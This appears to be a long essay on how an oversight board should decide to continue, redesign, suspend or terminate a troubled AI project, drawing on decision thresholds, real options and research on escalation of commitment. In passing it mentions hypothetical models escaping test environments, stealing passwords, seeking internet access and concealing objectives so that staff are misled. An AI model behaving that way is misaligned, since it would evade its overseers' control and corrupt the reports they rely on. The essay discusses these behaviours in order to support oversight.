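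| Probability of an inherent fault | Continue | Redesign | Terminate | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7.5 | 6.5 | 0 | Continue |
| 3% | −5.3 | 3.7 | 0 | Redesign |
| 10% | −41 | −3.9 | 0 | Terminate |

Continuing and redesigning are equally good when 10 − 510*p* = 7 − 109*p*, so *p* is about 0.75%. Redesigning and terminating are equally good when 7 = 109*p*, so *p* is about 6.4%. The board should let Egret continue if *p* is below 0.75%, redesign it if *p* is between the two figures and terminate it if *p* is above 6.4%.

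Doctors can use a rule of the same form. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, calculated two thresholds for a doctor who is unsure whether a patient has a disease. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the upper one, and test and act on the result if it is in between.

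A test is worth running only if its result could change the decision. After Egret's tests, the board can only go ahead or stop, and going ahead is worthwhile if the probability of an inherent fault is then below 2.0% (10 ÷ 510). Suppose *p* was 20% before the tests. Even if Egret passed, the probability would still be about 5%, so the board would have to end the project anyway and the testing would have been wasted.

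A failed test can also be awkward to act on, because the board may have to end a project that is probably sound. If *p* was 5% beforehand, a failure raises it to about 30%. Egret's managers will be right to point out that it is still more likely to be sound than not, but going ahead would have an expected value of about −140, so the board should end the project.

The thresholds also depend on whose losses count. If the developer expected to pay only a tenth of the damage, its managers would put the loss at 50. By their calculation, continuing is best up to a *p* of about 7.3%, and terminating is best only above about 37%. At a *p* of 7%, managers who calculated correctly would continue the project unchanged, while a board that counted everyone's losses would terminate it.

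### Weak tests and ignored results

If the tests catch only half of inherent faults, redesign is worth 7 − 259*p*, and termination becomes the best choice when *p* reaches about 2.7%. In this example, weak tests make a redesign less likely to reveal a fault that nobody can fix. They are therefore a reason to end the project sooner, although some members may see them as grounds for patience.

Suppose the tests catch 80% again, but managers override half of all adverse results, perhaps because they have promised customers a launch date. A sound Egret goes ahead 95% of the time, slightly more often than before, but one with an inherent fault goes ahead 60% of the time, three times as often as before. Redesign is now worth 9.5 × (1 − *p*) − 300*p* − 2, or 7.5 − 309.5*p*, so termination becomes the better choice when *p* exceeds about 2.4%.

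| Situation | Continue below | Terminate above |
|---|---|---|
| Tests catch 80%, managers obey | 0.75% | 6.4% |
| Tests catch 50%, managers obey | 1.2% | 2.7% |
| Tests catch 80%, managers override half of adverse results | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Tests catch 80%, managers override more than 71% of adverse results | 2.0% | 2.0% |

In the last row, redesign is never the best choice, because its tests cost money and rarely lead to termination. A board that doubts managers will obey a later order to stop therefore has reason to terminate sooner. At a *p* of 4%, a board should order a redesign if it trusts management, but end the project if it expects managers to override half of the adverse results.

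This calculation assumes that managers override results at random. If they could tell false alarms from real ones, some overrides would be useful. However, a good record of past overrides is weak evidence that they can. When *p* is 5%, about 70% of adverse results are false alarms, so managers who ignored every adverse result would usually be right.

The argument also assumes that managers would obey an order to terminate today but might ignore one next year. That may be true, because soon after an incident regulators and reporters are watching and the developer has not yet paid for a redesign. The board can also order steps that are hard to reverse, such as deleting the weights. But if managers would also defy half of the termination orders issued today, termination would be worth half as much as continuing, or 5 − 255*p*, instead of 0. It would then beat redesign only when *p* is above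 about 4.6%.

### Keeping the choice open

Suspending a project delays it but lets the board decide later, when it may know more. The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied a similar choice, in which a landowner can develop a piece of land now or leave it alone and decide later. Development is irreversible, and nobody yet knows how much people will value the land in its natural state. If the owner will learn more by waiting, then comparing the two options only by today's average estimates of their value undervalues waiting, because it leaves out the chance to act on the new information. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value."

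*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives a numerical example. A company can spend $800 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now. Next year the price will change permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, even though the company loses a year of sales. The option to wait is therefore worth $86.

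Acting at once can be better than waiting, even when the action is irreversible. Pindyck's company should build immediately if the factory costs less than $642, because the sales lost by waiting would then outweigh the benefit of learning the price first. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, make the same point about Arrow and Fisher's result, in which irreversibility reduces an action's net benefit but doesn't rule the action out.

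If the board has Egret's weights deleted, that exact model is lost, but the developer can pay to train something similar. Nobody could undo a disaster that Egret caused. Option value, the benefit of keeping choices open, is therefore a stronger argument against continuing than against terminating, though it favours suspension over both when better information is on the way.

If *p* is 10%, the board would terminate Egret if it had to choose today. Suppose researchers expect to have a better test in six months that catches 98% of inherent faults but still wrongly fails 10% of sound projects. Storing Egret until then costs 1, and the redesign still costs 2. Suspension is worth 9 × (1 − *p*) − 10*p* − 3, or 6 − 19*p*. At 10% this comes to 4.1, so the board should wait. Waiting is better than terminating unless *p* is above about 32%.

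But a stored model can lose its commercial value quickly, because rivals keep releasing better ones. If the six months cut the value of a sound Egret from 10 to 5, suspension at a *p* of 10% would be worth only 0.05.

### Mothballing and scrapping

In their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck analysed a company that can operate a plant or ship, mothball it or scrap it. Mothballing means paying to keep it in storage so that the company can use it again.

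In *Oversupply of Offshore Drilling Rigs and Optimal Strategy*, Martin and Brandão applied this model to large drillships, which oil companies hire by the day. The daily rate fell from about $620,000 at the end of 2012 to $200,000 at the end of 2016. By December 2018, owners had mothballed 52 of the world's 109 working-age drillships. In the model, an owner should mothball a ship when the rate falls below about $69,000 a day and return it to service only when the rate rises above about $203,000. If the rate for a mothballed ship falls below about $61,000, the owner should scrap it.

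Martin and Brandão used a rate of about $114,000 for late 2018. At that rate, an owner should keep a working ship in service and a mothballed ship in storage, even if the two are identical, because switching is expensive. Bringing a ship back costs about $60 million. Similarly, a board may find that the evidence does not justify restarting a stopped project, even though it would not have justified stopping it.

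Martin and Brandão estimate that an owner should scrap a ship without mothballing it first if storage costs more than about $7 million a year, or if bringing the ship back would cost more than about $85 million. They also find that mothballing makes sense only if the annual volatility of rates is above about 30%. If rates hardly change, a ship that is unprofitable now will probably stay unprofitable.

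A review board can ask similar questions about a suspended AI project:

- What does it cost each month to guard the weights and keep the team together?
- What would a restart cost, including new tests and a new safety case?
- What else could the staff and computers be doing?
- How much is the evidence about the fault likely to change?

Real mine owners behave roughly as this theory predicts. In *When are real options exercised*, Moel and Tufano (1999) followed 285 North American gold mines from 1988 to 1997. Closures depended on the gold price, its volatility and each mine's costs, and open mines tended to stay open while closed mines tended to stay closed. Companies closed 213 of the mines at least once and later reopened only 26 of those. Many of the 213 had run out of gold or had other physical problems, but the ratio was similar for decisions companies made for economic reasons, with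 86 closures and 10 reopenings. The true reopening rate was probably somewhat higher, because many mines closed in 1997 and had little time to reopen before the study ended.

A board that suspends a project should therefore not assume that the project can return to where it was. Moel and Tufano also found that whether a company closed a mine depended on how profitable its other mines and businesses were, which has nothing to do with the mine's own merits. An AI developer's finances could likewise influence a decision to restart a project.

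### When waiting is the wrong choice

A suspended AI model may do more harm than a mothballed ship, and its owner may have less freedom to decide its future. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of when companies should adopt AI, cites earlier work on when a sequence of decisions is a real option. The decision-maker needs a credible right to choose later, a limit on losses in the meantime and a meaningful decision still to make. A suspended AI project can lack any of these.

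If no informative test is expected, the board has no reason to wait. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) showed that Arrow and Fisher's option value is mathematically the same as Dixit and Pindyck's, and that both depend on learning something by waiting. In the Egret example, a board that waited six months for a test that never arrived would lose 1 and then terminate. Before suspending a project, a board should ask the investigators what they expect to know by the end of the suspension and which result would lead it to terminate. If they can't answer, the board is probably suspending the project just to avoid deciding.

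Sometimes investigators can learn what they need only by running the model. Fisher and Hanemann discuss the equivalent problem in oil exploration, where a company may have to drill to find out whether a site contains oil. This strengthens the case for letting a little of the work go ahead. How much work the board should allow depends on how quickly the information arrives. If 30 runs on isolated computers would reveal most of it, the board should allow 30 runs and keep everything else suspended.

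Investigators' findings may also go out of date. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the value of a short pause in AI development. In its formula, a pause is worth more if much of the danger lies ahead and if the new knowledge will still apply to the later systems that create it. The formula also subtracts a term that rises with a system's capability and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. A pause at a dangerous level of capability can therefore do more harm than good if developers learn little from it.

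Merely keeping the system can also be dangerous. Thieves could steal Egret's weights, or an employee could run a copy without permission. Suppose either would cause a loss of 500. At a *p* of 10%, suspension was worth 4.1, so a chance of about 0.8% of theft or unauthorized use over the six months would make termination better. A board that can't show that the developer's security keeps the risk below this level should order the weights deleted, even if it expects a good test.

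The restart decision may also be biased, in which case the board can't rely on its right to choose later. If managers override half of adverse results, the excellent new test hardly helps. Suspension would be worth 6.5 − 264.5*p*, so termination would become the better choice once *p* exceeds about 2.5%, almost the same threshold as with the ordinary test. At a *p* of 10%, an override rate of only about 8.5%, or one adverse result in 12, removes the advantage of waiting. Before paying for a better test, a board in this position should make sure that managers can't ignore the result.

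### When nobody can defend a probability

The board may be unable to turn its test results into a single value of *p*, but often it doesn't need one. If every member agrees that *p* is between 1% and 5%, redesign is the best choice across the whole range, and if they agree that it is between 8% and 40%, termination is the best choice. The exact value matters only when the range crosses a threshold.

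If the members can say only that *p* is between 1% and 10%, they could use the worst-case rule, which selects the option whose worst result is least bad. They could also use minimax regret, which selects the option with the smallest maximum regret. An option's regret is the difference between its value and the value of the best option the board could have chosen.

| Option | Value if *p* is 1% | Value if *p* is 10% | Largest regret |
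|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 4.9 | −41 | 41 |
| Redesign | 5.9 | −3.9 | 3.9 |
| Terminate | 0 | 0 | 5.9 |

The worst-case rule selects termination, because the other options can have negative values. Minimax regret selects redesign, because its maximum regret, 3.9, is the lowest. Neither rule requires an estimate of where *p* lies in the range.

However, both rules depend heavily on the ends of the range. If the members raised the upper end from 10% to 12%, the largest regret from redesign would rise to about 6.1, and minimax regret would select termination. A member who wants to end Egret therefore only has to argue for 12%, and probably nobody can explain why 10% is better. The members make the real judgement when they choose the range, even though the rule looks objective.

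The board could instead ignore probabilities and consider only two possibilities, that Egret is sound and that its fault is inherent. Both rules then select termination. Minimax regret would also select termination for any project with the same tests and costs if someone could imagine it causing damage worth more than about four times the project's value. That probably includes every frontier model, even those that have never had an incident, so a board that applied the rule consistently would end all of them.

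The worst-case rule can also forbid termination if someone thinks of a bad enough consequence of it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers a proposed treaty to halt work towards superintelligence. Wrongly refusing the treaty could lead to human extinction, while wrongly accepting it could mean losing economic, military and medical benefits and falling behind countries that don't sign. Extinction is clearly worse. But Egret's managers could claim that ending the project would let a careless rival take the lead and cause a loss of 600, which continuing would prevent. The worst-case rule would then favour continuing, and the board could not reject the managers' story as far-fetched, because the rule ignores how likely each outcome is.

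Even so, the worst-case rule has some appeal when nobody could recover from the loss. Suppose 100 boards each face a project like Egret with a *p* of 0.7%, and each correctly calculates that continuing is best. The chance that at least one of the projects has an inherent fault is about 50%. The gains from the other projects are large enough to cover a financial loss, but they don't make up for the loss of millions of lives. When lives are at stake on that scale, a board could reasonably set a much lower limit on *p* than the expected values suggest.

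The precautionary principle is a less mechanical approach. Governments adopted a moderate version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This version would support suspending Egret while investigators work, but it doesn't settle whether to end the project. Stronger versions require anyone proposing an activity to prove it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong version forbids every course of action, including regulation, because each carries some risk.

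A board can partly answer Sunstein by deciding who has to prove what. It could require Egret's managers to show that *p* is below 6.4% before it considers a redesign, and end the project if they can't. Managers with good evidence could meet this requirement, so the rule doesn't forbid everything. The board would have to choose and defend the 6.4%, along with the estimates of damage and test accuracy behind it. Publishing those figures would let outsiders challenge them. If the members' range for *p* still spans the threshold and no test could narrow it, termination is more defensible, because people who never agreed to the risk would suffer most of the harm.

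### Combining the members' estimates

Members of a board will often disagree about *p*, and how they combine their estimates can decide the outcome. Suppose five members put it at 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 2% and 30%. The board would lean towards terminating the project if it used the average, 6.9%, and towards redesigning it if it used the median, 1%. If each member voted according to their own estimate, one would vote to continue, three to redesign and one to terminate.

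The average is the right figure if each member is equally likely to be correct, because in this example it gives the same answer as averaging the values the members would place on each option. But it also lets one person decide the result. Without the member who said 30%, the average would be about 1.1%. The median prevents this, but it would be the same whether that member had said 3% or 90%, so a board that uses it would ignore a warning that may be well founded.

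Another method is to average the logarithms of the odds, which reduces the influence of one extreme estimate without ignoring it. Here it gives about 2.1%. Ville Satopää and colleagues found in 2014 that a version of this method predicted geopolitical events better than a simple average did. But a board has much less reason to trust any formula, because it often doesn't learn whether its estimates were right, while forecasters on such questions soon do.

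The board should first find out why one member is so much more worried. Members can write down their estimates privately before anyone speaks, so that they don't just follow the chair. They then explain their reasons and estimate again. This is close to the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. If the worried member has read the agents' transcripts and the others have read only management's summary, the others should probably move towards 30%. If everyone read the same summary, the others' agreement is weak evidence, because they could all be repeating the summary's mistakes.

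Two members can also agree about *p* and still disagree about what to do. If both put it at 4%, a member who trusts the managers will favour redesign, while one who expects them to ignore half of the adverse results will favour termination. The board should therefore collect separate estimates of *p*, of how well the tests work and of how often managers will act on the results. Otherwise, members who disagree about the managers may spend hours arguing about the model.

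Voting can create a different problem, because the result can depend on whether members vote on the claims behind a decision or on the decision itself. Suppose three members agree that they should terminate a project if the fault is probably inherent and the available tests would miss it. Ana accepts both claims, Ben accepts only that the fault is probably inherent, and Chloe accepts only that the tests would miss it. Each claim passes by two votes to one, but a direct vote to terminate fails because only Ana supports it. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit showed in 2002 that no simple change to the voting procedure fully removes this kind of conflict. The board should decide before an incident whether it will vote on the claims or on the outcome, because a chair who chose the method afterwards could determine the result.

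It also needs a rule for ties. If ending a project requires a majority and the project otherwise continues, a tie lets a possibly dangerous project go ahead. It would be better to require a majority to resume work, so that a tie keeps the project suspended. With the 90-day limit suggested for Heron, the project would eventually end if the board remained evenly split. Requiring a two-thirds majority for termination would be hard to justify when wrongly continuing is 50 times as bad as wrongly stopping. Seven of 12 members could then believe a project was too dangerous and still be unable to end it.

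### Recording dissent

A member who loses the vote should be able to record a written dissent that gives their estimate of *p*, the reasons for it and the evidence that would change their mind. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's formal programme for differing professional opinions, an employee can file a written disagreement with a decision, have a panel review it, and appeal the outcome. An AI review board could offer its technical staff the same procedure.

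A dissent is most useful if it includes a prediction. Suppose a member who opposes restarting Egret writes that its agents will look for another route onto the internet within a month. The board can agree in advance to stop work and vote again if this happens. The dissenter then doesn't have to persuade reluctant colleagues to reopen the decision.

Members may be reluctant to write down their doubts if a court could later order the company to hand over the record, and the company's lawyers may prefer short minutes. A board can reduce this pressure by requiring every member, including those who voted with the majority, to fill in the same form after every incident. Written estimates would then be routine, and it would be harder to explain why an estimate was missing than why it raised concerns.

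## Why organisations keep projects alive after bad news

A board can conclude that it should end a project and still keep it going. Its members may be defending their own earlier decision. Finishing a bad project can bring greater rewards than abandoning it, the company may have little else to sell, and the worst news may never reach the board. Most research on these pressures comes from laboratories, banks and drug companies, but all of these pressures also affect AI developers.

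### Defending an earlier decision

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course because of what has already gone into it. The psychologist Barry Staw demonstrated it in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), an experiment in which 240 business students each played the financial vice-president of an imaginary company. Half chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for research, while the others read that someone else had chosen. Each student then learned that the chosen division had done either well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two. The table shows how much the chosen division received on average.

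| Who made the first decision | The division did well | The division did badly |
|---|---|---|
| The student | $9.2 million | $13.1 million |
| Someone else | $8.4 million | $9.4 million |

Students who had picked the failing division themselves gave it nearly $4 million more than students who had inherited it. A failing division may need more money to recover, but this was equally true for both groups, so it doesn't explain the difference. Staw attributed the difference to the first group's wish to justify their original decision. Board members who approved Heron's training run would have the same motive after Heron escaped.

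Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer studied the effect of sunk costs (money already spent) in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985). In one study, a university theatre randomly charged 60 season-ticket buyers the full price of $15 or gave them a discount of $2 or $7. Over the first half of the season, people who had paid full price went to 4.1 plays on average, and those with either discount went to about 3.3. The difference disappeared in the second half, so the effect of a payment may fade with time.

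They also asked people to imagine running a company that could spend its last $1 million of research money on a plane that radar could not detect. A competitor already had a better one. When the company had already spent $9 million on the plane, 41 of 48 people chose to finish it. When it had spent nothing, only 10 of 60 chose to build it.

Donald Conlon and Howard Garland pointed out in 1993 that a project with a lot of money already spent on it is usually also close to completion. When they varied the two separately, closeness to completion strongly affected people's willingness to continue, and the amount spent had little effect. However, *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012), a meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues covering several decades of studies, found that both sunk costs and personal responsibility increased escalation. Much of this evidence comes from students spending imaginary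 money, so it is better evidence that the bias exists than of how strong it would be among company directors.

### When finishing a bad project pays

A project can also survive without anyone making a mistake about sunk costs. The Hungarian economist János Kornai used the term "soft budget constraint" for state-owned companies that overspent because they expected the government to rescue them. Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin showed in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (1995) that even an investor who cares only about profit may carry out the same kind of rescue.

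In a simple version of their model, managers ask an investor for $100 million. The managers know whether their project is good or poor, but the investor does not.

1. A good project is complete after the first $100 million and returns $150 million.
2. A poor project is still unfinished at that point and worth nothing. Another $100 million would complete it, and it would then return $130 million.
3. A completed poor project therefore loses $70 million overall, and the investor would have refused it if she had known.
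4. By the time she finds out, the first $100 million is gone. Stopping leaves her with a loss of $100 million, and finishing reduces the loss to $70 million, so she finishes.
5. The managers expected this. They would rather run a poor project to completion than have no project, so they asked for the money.

If she funds six good projects and four poor ones, she earns $300 million on the good ones and loses $280 million on the poor ones. If managers believed that she would stop every poor project, they would propose only good ones, and she would keep the whole $300 million. But they don't believe it, because they can make the same calculation she can. This is a form of time inconsistency, which makes a stopping rule hard to enforce.

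The investor's decision depends on whose losses she counts. Suppose that finishing a poor project would also cause an average of $50 million in damage to other people. Finishing would then cost $150 million in total and return $130 million, yet the investor would still gain $30 million. Teaching a board about sunk costs would not help here, since the investor already ignores the first $100 million.

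Dewatripont and Maskin found that an investor's threat to stop a project becomes believable when she has no more money. To finish it, she must offer a second investor most of what the project earns. She then has less reason to supervise it closely, so it earns less. If the expected return falls from $130 million to $95 million, nobody will put in another $100 million, and the managers know the project will stop.

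A leading AI developer may have enough money to continue a troubled project without convincing new investors to fund it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that by June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had about $131 billion on hand. It raised another $81 billion in November by selling shares to the public, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic could use this money to finish a troubled model, but it could also absorb the cost of ending one.

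### Companies with one important project

Ilan Guedj and David Scharfstein compared small and large drug companies in *Organizational Scope and Investment* (2004), using 235 cancer drugs that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. Phase I trials mainly test whether a drug is safe and at what dose, Phase II trials look for signs that it works, and Phase III trials test it on many more patients.

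Companies that had never brought a drug to market were more likely than established ones to move a drug from Phase I to Phase II. But their Phase II results were much less promising, and their drugs were less likely to go on to Phase III or win approval. If the only difference were that these companies had worse drugs, they would probably have dropped more of them after Phase I. Guedj and Scharfstein concluded that managers were reluctant to abandon their only viable drug, while managers with several drugs in development could drop a weak one.

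The pattern was stronger among young companies with large cash reserves. This fits the soft budget constraint, since a manager with cash can keep developing a weak drug without asking anyone.

The largest AI developers look more like the established drug companies because they sell several models, but those models often share data, training methods and scoring software. If the scoring taught Heron to steal passwords, it may have taught the company's other models something similar, and a board that condemned the method would threaten all of them. Before an incident, a board should ask what the company would sell over the following year if its main project ended. If the company would have nothing competitive to sell, the board should expect fierce resistance and might ask the company to develop an alternative.

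### Bad news that gets lost

The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser found in 1970 that people pass on good news more readily than bad news, even when the bad news is not their fault. They named this the MUM effect, for "keeping mum about undesirable messages". At work, people may also fear that delivering bad news will harm their careers. When Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), 85% remembered a time when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss.

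Reports can also mislead without leaving anything out. Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007) surveyed managers of software projects and found that the managers biased 60% of their status reports, and that the bias was twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. Small losses add up as a warning passes from person to person. If it must pass through four people and each has an 80% chance of passing it on intact, it has a 41% chance of reaching the board intact.

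People may ignore a warning even after they receive it. Cuellar, Keil and Johnson called this the "deaf effect" in 2006, after an experiment in which people were more willing to continue a troubled software project if they thought the person reporting the trouble lacked credibility. Executives can therefore protect a project by questioning its critics' judgement. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, killing seven people, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000.

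There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI hid the agents' message board from the leaders who handled the July incident. People closer to the work may not have realised how important it was. A rule that sends every report of a certain kind straight to the review board would help in that case, but a rule that punishes concealment would not.

AI companies have an unusual version of this problem because they increasingly rely on AI models to do the work and check it. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic's warning to investors that its models perform a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work. Anthropic adds that it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned as they get better at concealing their objectives. A board could then receive a reassuring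 report from honest staff who had been misled by a model.

### Good reasons to carry on

Continuing a project after bad news is sometimes rational. If a company has spent $90 million on a project that needs another $10 million and will then earn $30 million, it should finish, even though it would not have started a $100 million project to earn $30 million. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon argued in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010) that past spending can be informative, because a team that has worked through many difficulties may be close to solving the last one. A company that often abandons projects may also find it harder to attract partners and staff.

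Board members can separate these reasons from self-justification by imagining that another company has just given them the project. They would then consider only the remaining costs, the likely benefits and the risks to everyone affected. Carrying on is reasonable if they would start work on the project today, but if they would turn it down, they are probably continuing because of its history.

### Commercial pressure on AI developers in 2026

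The best public source on these pressures at an AI developer is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* gives Anthropic's revenue as $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, puts revenue for the third quarter alone at $16.8 billion. He considers 45% growth in three months disappointing by Anthropic's standards, and attributes the disappointing result partly to customers' dislike of several of its models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. If he is right, a company that ends its best model could lose customers within months.

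Anthropic has also committed to buying at least $518 billion of computing over ten years, according to 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*, which cites Reuters. For about 80% of this, Anthropic either cannot cancel or must pay even if it doesn't use the capacity. Totals vary with what they include. Mowshowitz quotes a figure of about $450 billion from the *Wall Street Journal* and arrives at roughly $800 billion himself.

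Based on the Reuters figures, the fixed part averages about $41 billion a year, more than Anthropic's revenue of $35 billion in the 12 months to September. Anthropic may still be able to pay, because its revenue is growing quickly and the payments are spread unevenly. But its income depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its costs are fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning that slower growth could strain its finances and raise the risk of default.

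These contracts are a weaker reason to keep any one project going than their size suggests, because the company can use the same computers for a different model. If a board ended Heron, for example, the company could use the freed computers for Egret. The contracts are a strong reason not to stop all large training runs, because the company would then be paying for machines it couldn't fully use.

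Ending a line of research could be harder still. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, is the core of Anthropic's business plan and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. In this respect, Anthropic resembles a drug company with a single drug. If a board concluded that recursive self-improvement research was too dangerous, it would be rejecting the plan that investors had just paid for.

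Share ownership can make it easier or harder to end a project. Mowshowitz explains that the founders collectively hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many new shares Anthropic issues, so outside shareholders angry about a termination could not outvote them. But the founders also started the company's main projects, so they are the people Staw's experiment would lead us to worry about. Employees own shares too, and ending a valuable project could reduce the savings of the engineers who have to carry out the order.

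A stock market listing adds regular results and a share price that everyone can see. Outlook India's *Anthropic's IPO Reality Check* reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, so it may soon face the same scrutiny. In CBS News's *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton business school said that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race "while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety". The critic Dave Karpf concludes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that companies racing for customers and investment shouldn't regulate themselves, even if their leaders' concern is genuine.

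A company's share price doesn't always fall when it announces a delay. ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% on the day it announced its six-week postponement, though the company also joined a major stock index that day. Ending a project might worry investors far more than delaying it.

Companies also have a commercial reason to stop. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring "sweeping regulatory responses" that hurt its business. But a developer would share that cost with its competitors while keeping the income from a risky model. Insurers could correct some of this imbalance by charging more for dangerous projects. Nolan reports, however, that Anthropic doubts whether the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophe. The company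 could not pay for one itself either, so its accounts would understate the potential loss.

### "If we stop, someone worse will continue"

Executives can accept that a project is dangerous and still argue against ending it, on the grounds that a less careful rival would carry on. In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable" because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so an American company that stopped alone would not delay the technology for long.

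He also believes that a careful company can improve the whole industry. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he finds that those companies soon become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". It works best for the company in the lead, though he admits that its lead also speeds up the others.

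The argument for keeping a project because of a rival is sound if the rival would continue, would be less careful, and would be less dangerous if the project were kept. Managers can often show that a rival will continue, but they will find it much harder to show that keeping a faulty model reduces the danger from a rival's model.

Suppose Egret has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a rival's model has a 15% chance. If the board ends Egret, the risk is 15%. If Egret continues and has no effect on the rival, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 23.5%, assuming the two risks are independent. Egret would have to cut the rival's risk to about 5.6% to bring the total back down to 15%. If Egret's own risk were only 1%, cutting the rival's to 14.1% would be enough. The risk from a rival can therefore justify continuing a fairly safe project, but it is weak support for continuing one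 that has just broken out of its test environment.

If nobody connects it to the particular project, the argument that careless rivals will go ahead anyway could be used to defend any model, however dangerous. Rivals could use it too, each judging for itself that the others are careless. Anthropic cited its competitors when it dropped its pledge to pause, and they could have cited Anthropic. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) raises the objection that Anthropic's racing induces others to race, and that it could set an example from second place.

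Amodei has promised to stop if Anthropic concludes that nobody can build AI safely, which implies that even he doesn't think competition outweighs every danger. A board can reason the same way about a single model with a fault that nobody can fix. It should also ask how long a replacement would take. If a safer model would be ready in four months and the nearest authoritarian rival is at least six months behind, ending Egret would use up much of the lead but not all of it. If a replacement would take two years, the managers have a stronger case for keeping Egret.

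An agreement between developers would weaken the rival argument further. The table gives invented values for one of two developers, each with a dangerous project.

| | Rival continues | Rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| Developer continues | 2 | 8 |
| Developer stops | 0 | 6 |

Whatever the rival does, the developer gets 2 more by continuing than by stopping. The rival faces the same choice, so both continue and get 2 each, when they could have had 6 each if both had stopped. Suppose both sign an agreement with a penalty of 3 for breaking it. Continuing would then be worth −1 if the rival continues and 5 if the rival stops, compared with 0 and 6 for stopping, so both developers do better by stopping.

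The penalty works only if someone can detect a breach. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei described outside evaluators inside each company as the key step for verifying such agreements. He argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", but that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law, for example, often forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he wants a law because, as he argued more recently, one company could endanger the public by backing out of voluntary commitments.

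A national law would not solve the problem of competition from China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues for pausing AI research first, to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. Lifland thinks a purely domestic slowdown can't be enough, because making AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. China might use the pause to catch up, and nobody can know beforehand how it would respond.

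Most of these proposals would slow development without ending any project. Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Developers could also agree to end any project that shows certain faults, such as repeated escapes after a repair. A board could then order a project to end, knowing that rival developers had accepted the same rule.

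### Remedies that organisations have tried

The simplest remedy for escalation is to let someone else decide. Staw, Barsade and Koput tested this outside the laboratory in *Escalation at the Credit Window* (1997), which followed 132 Californian banks for nine years. Banks whose senior managers had left were more likely to set money aside for bad loans and to write them off. New managers may have judged the loans more objectively because they hadn't approved them. They may also have wanted to blame their predecessors and report all the losses at once, so that later results would look better.

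After an incident, an AI developer could let directors who had not approved the project decide whether to continue it. They would still need to question the people who had approved it, since those people know it best. Transferring the decision is difficult at a company whose founders control the votes, and an outside panel might be the only group there with no earlier decision to defend.

A company can also pay a separate team to find out whether a project should continue. In 2002, the drug company Eli Lilly set up Chorus, a small unit independent of its main development organisation, to learn quickly and cheaply whether a drug was likely to work before Lilly committed to large trials. Owens and colleagues reported in *A Decade of Innovation in Pharmaceutical R&D* (2015) that Chorus had substantially reduced time and cost compared with conventional development. They were describing their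 own programme, and Lilly did not assign drugs to it at random, so some of the improvement may have come from the choice of drugs.

An equivalent team at an AI company would need its own computing budget as well as its own staff, because managers could otherwise block a damaging test by denying the team computing power. The company should judge the team by whether its findings prove correct. If it judged the team by how many projects survived, the team would soon stop finding faults.

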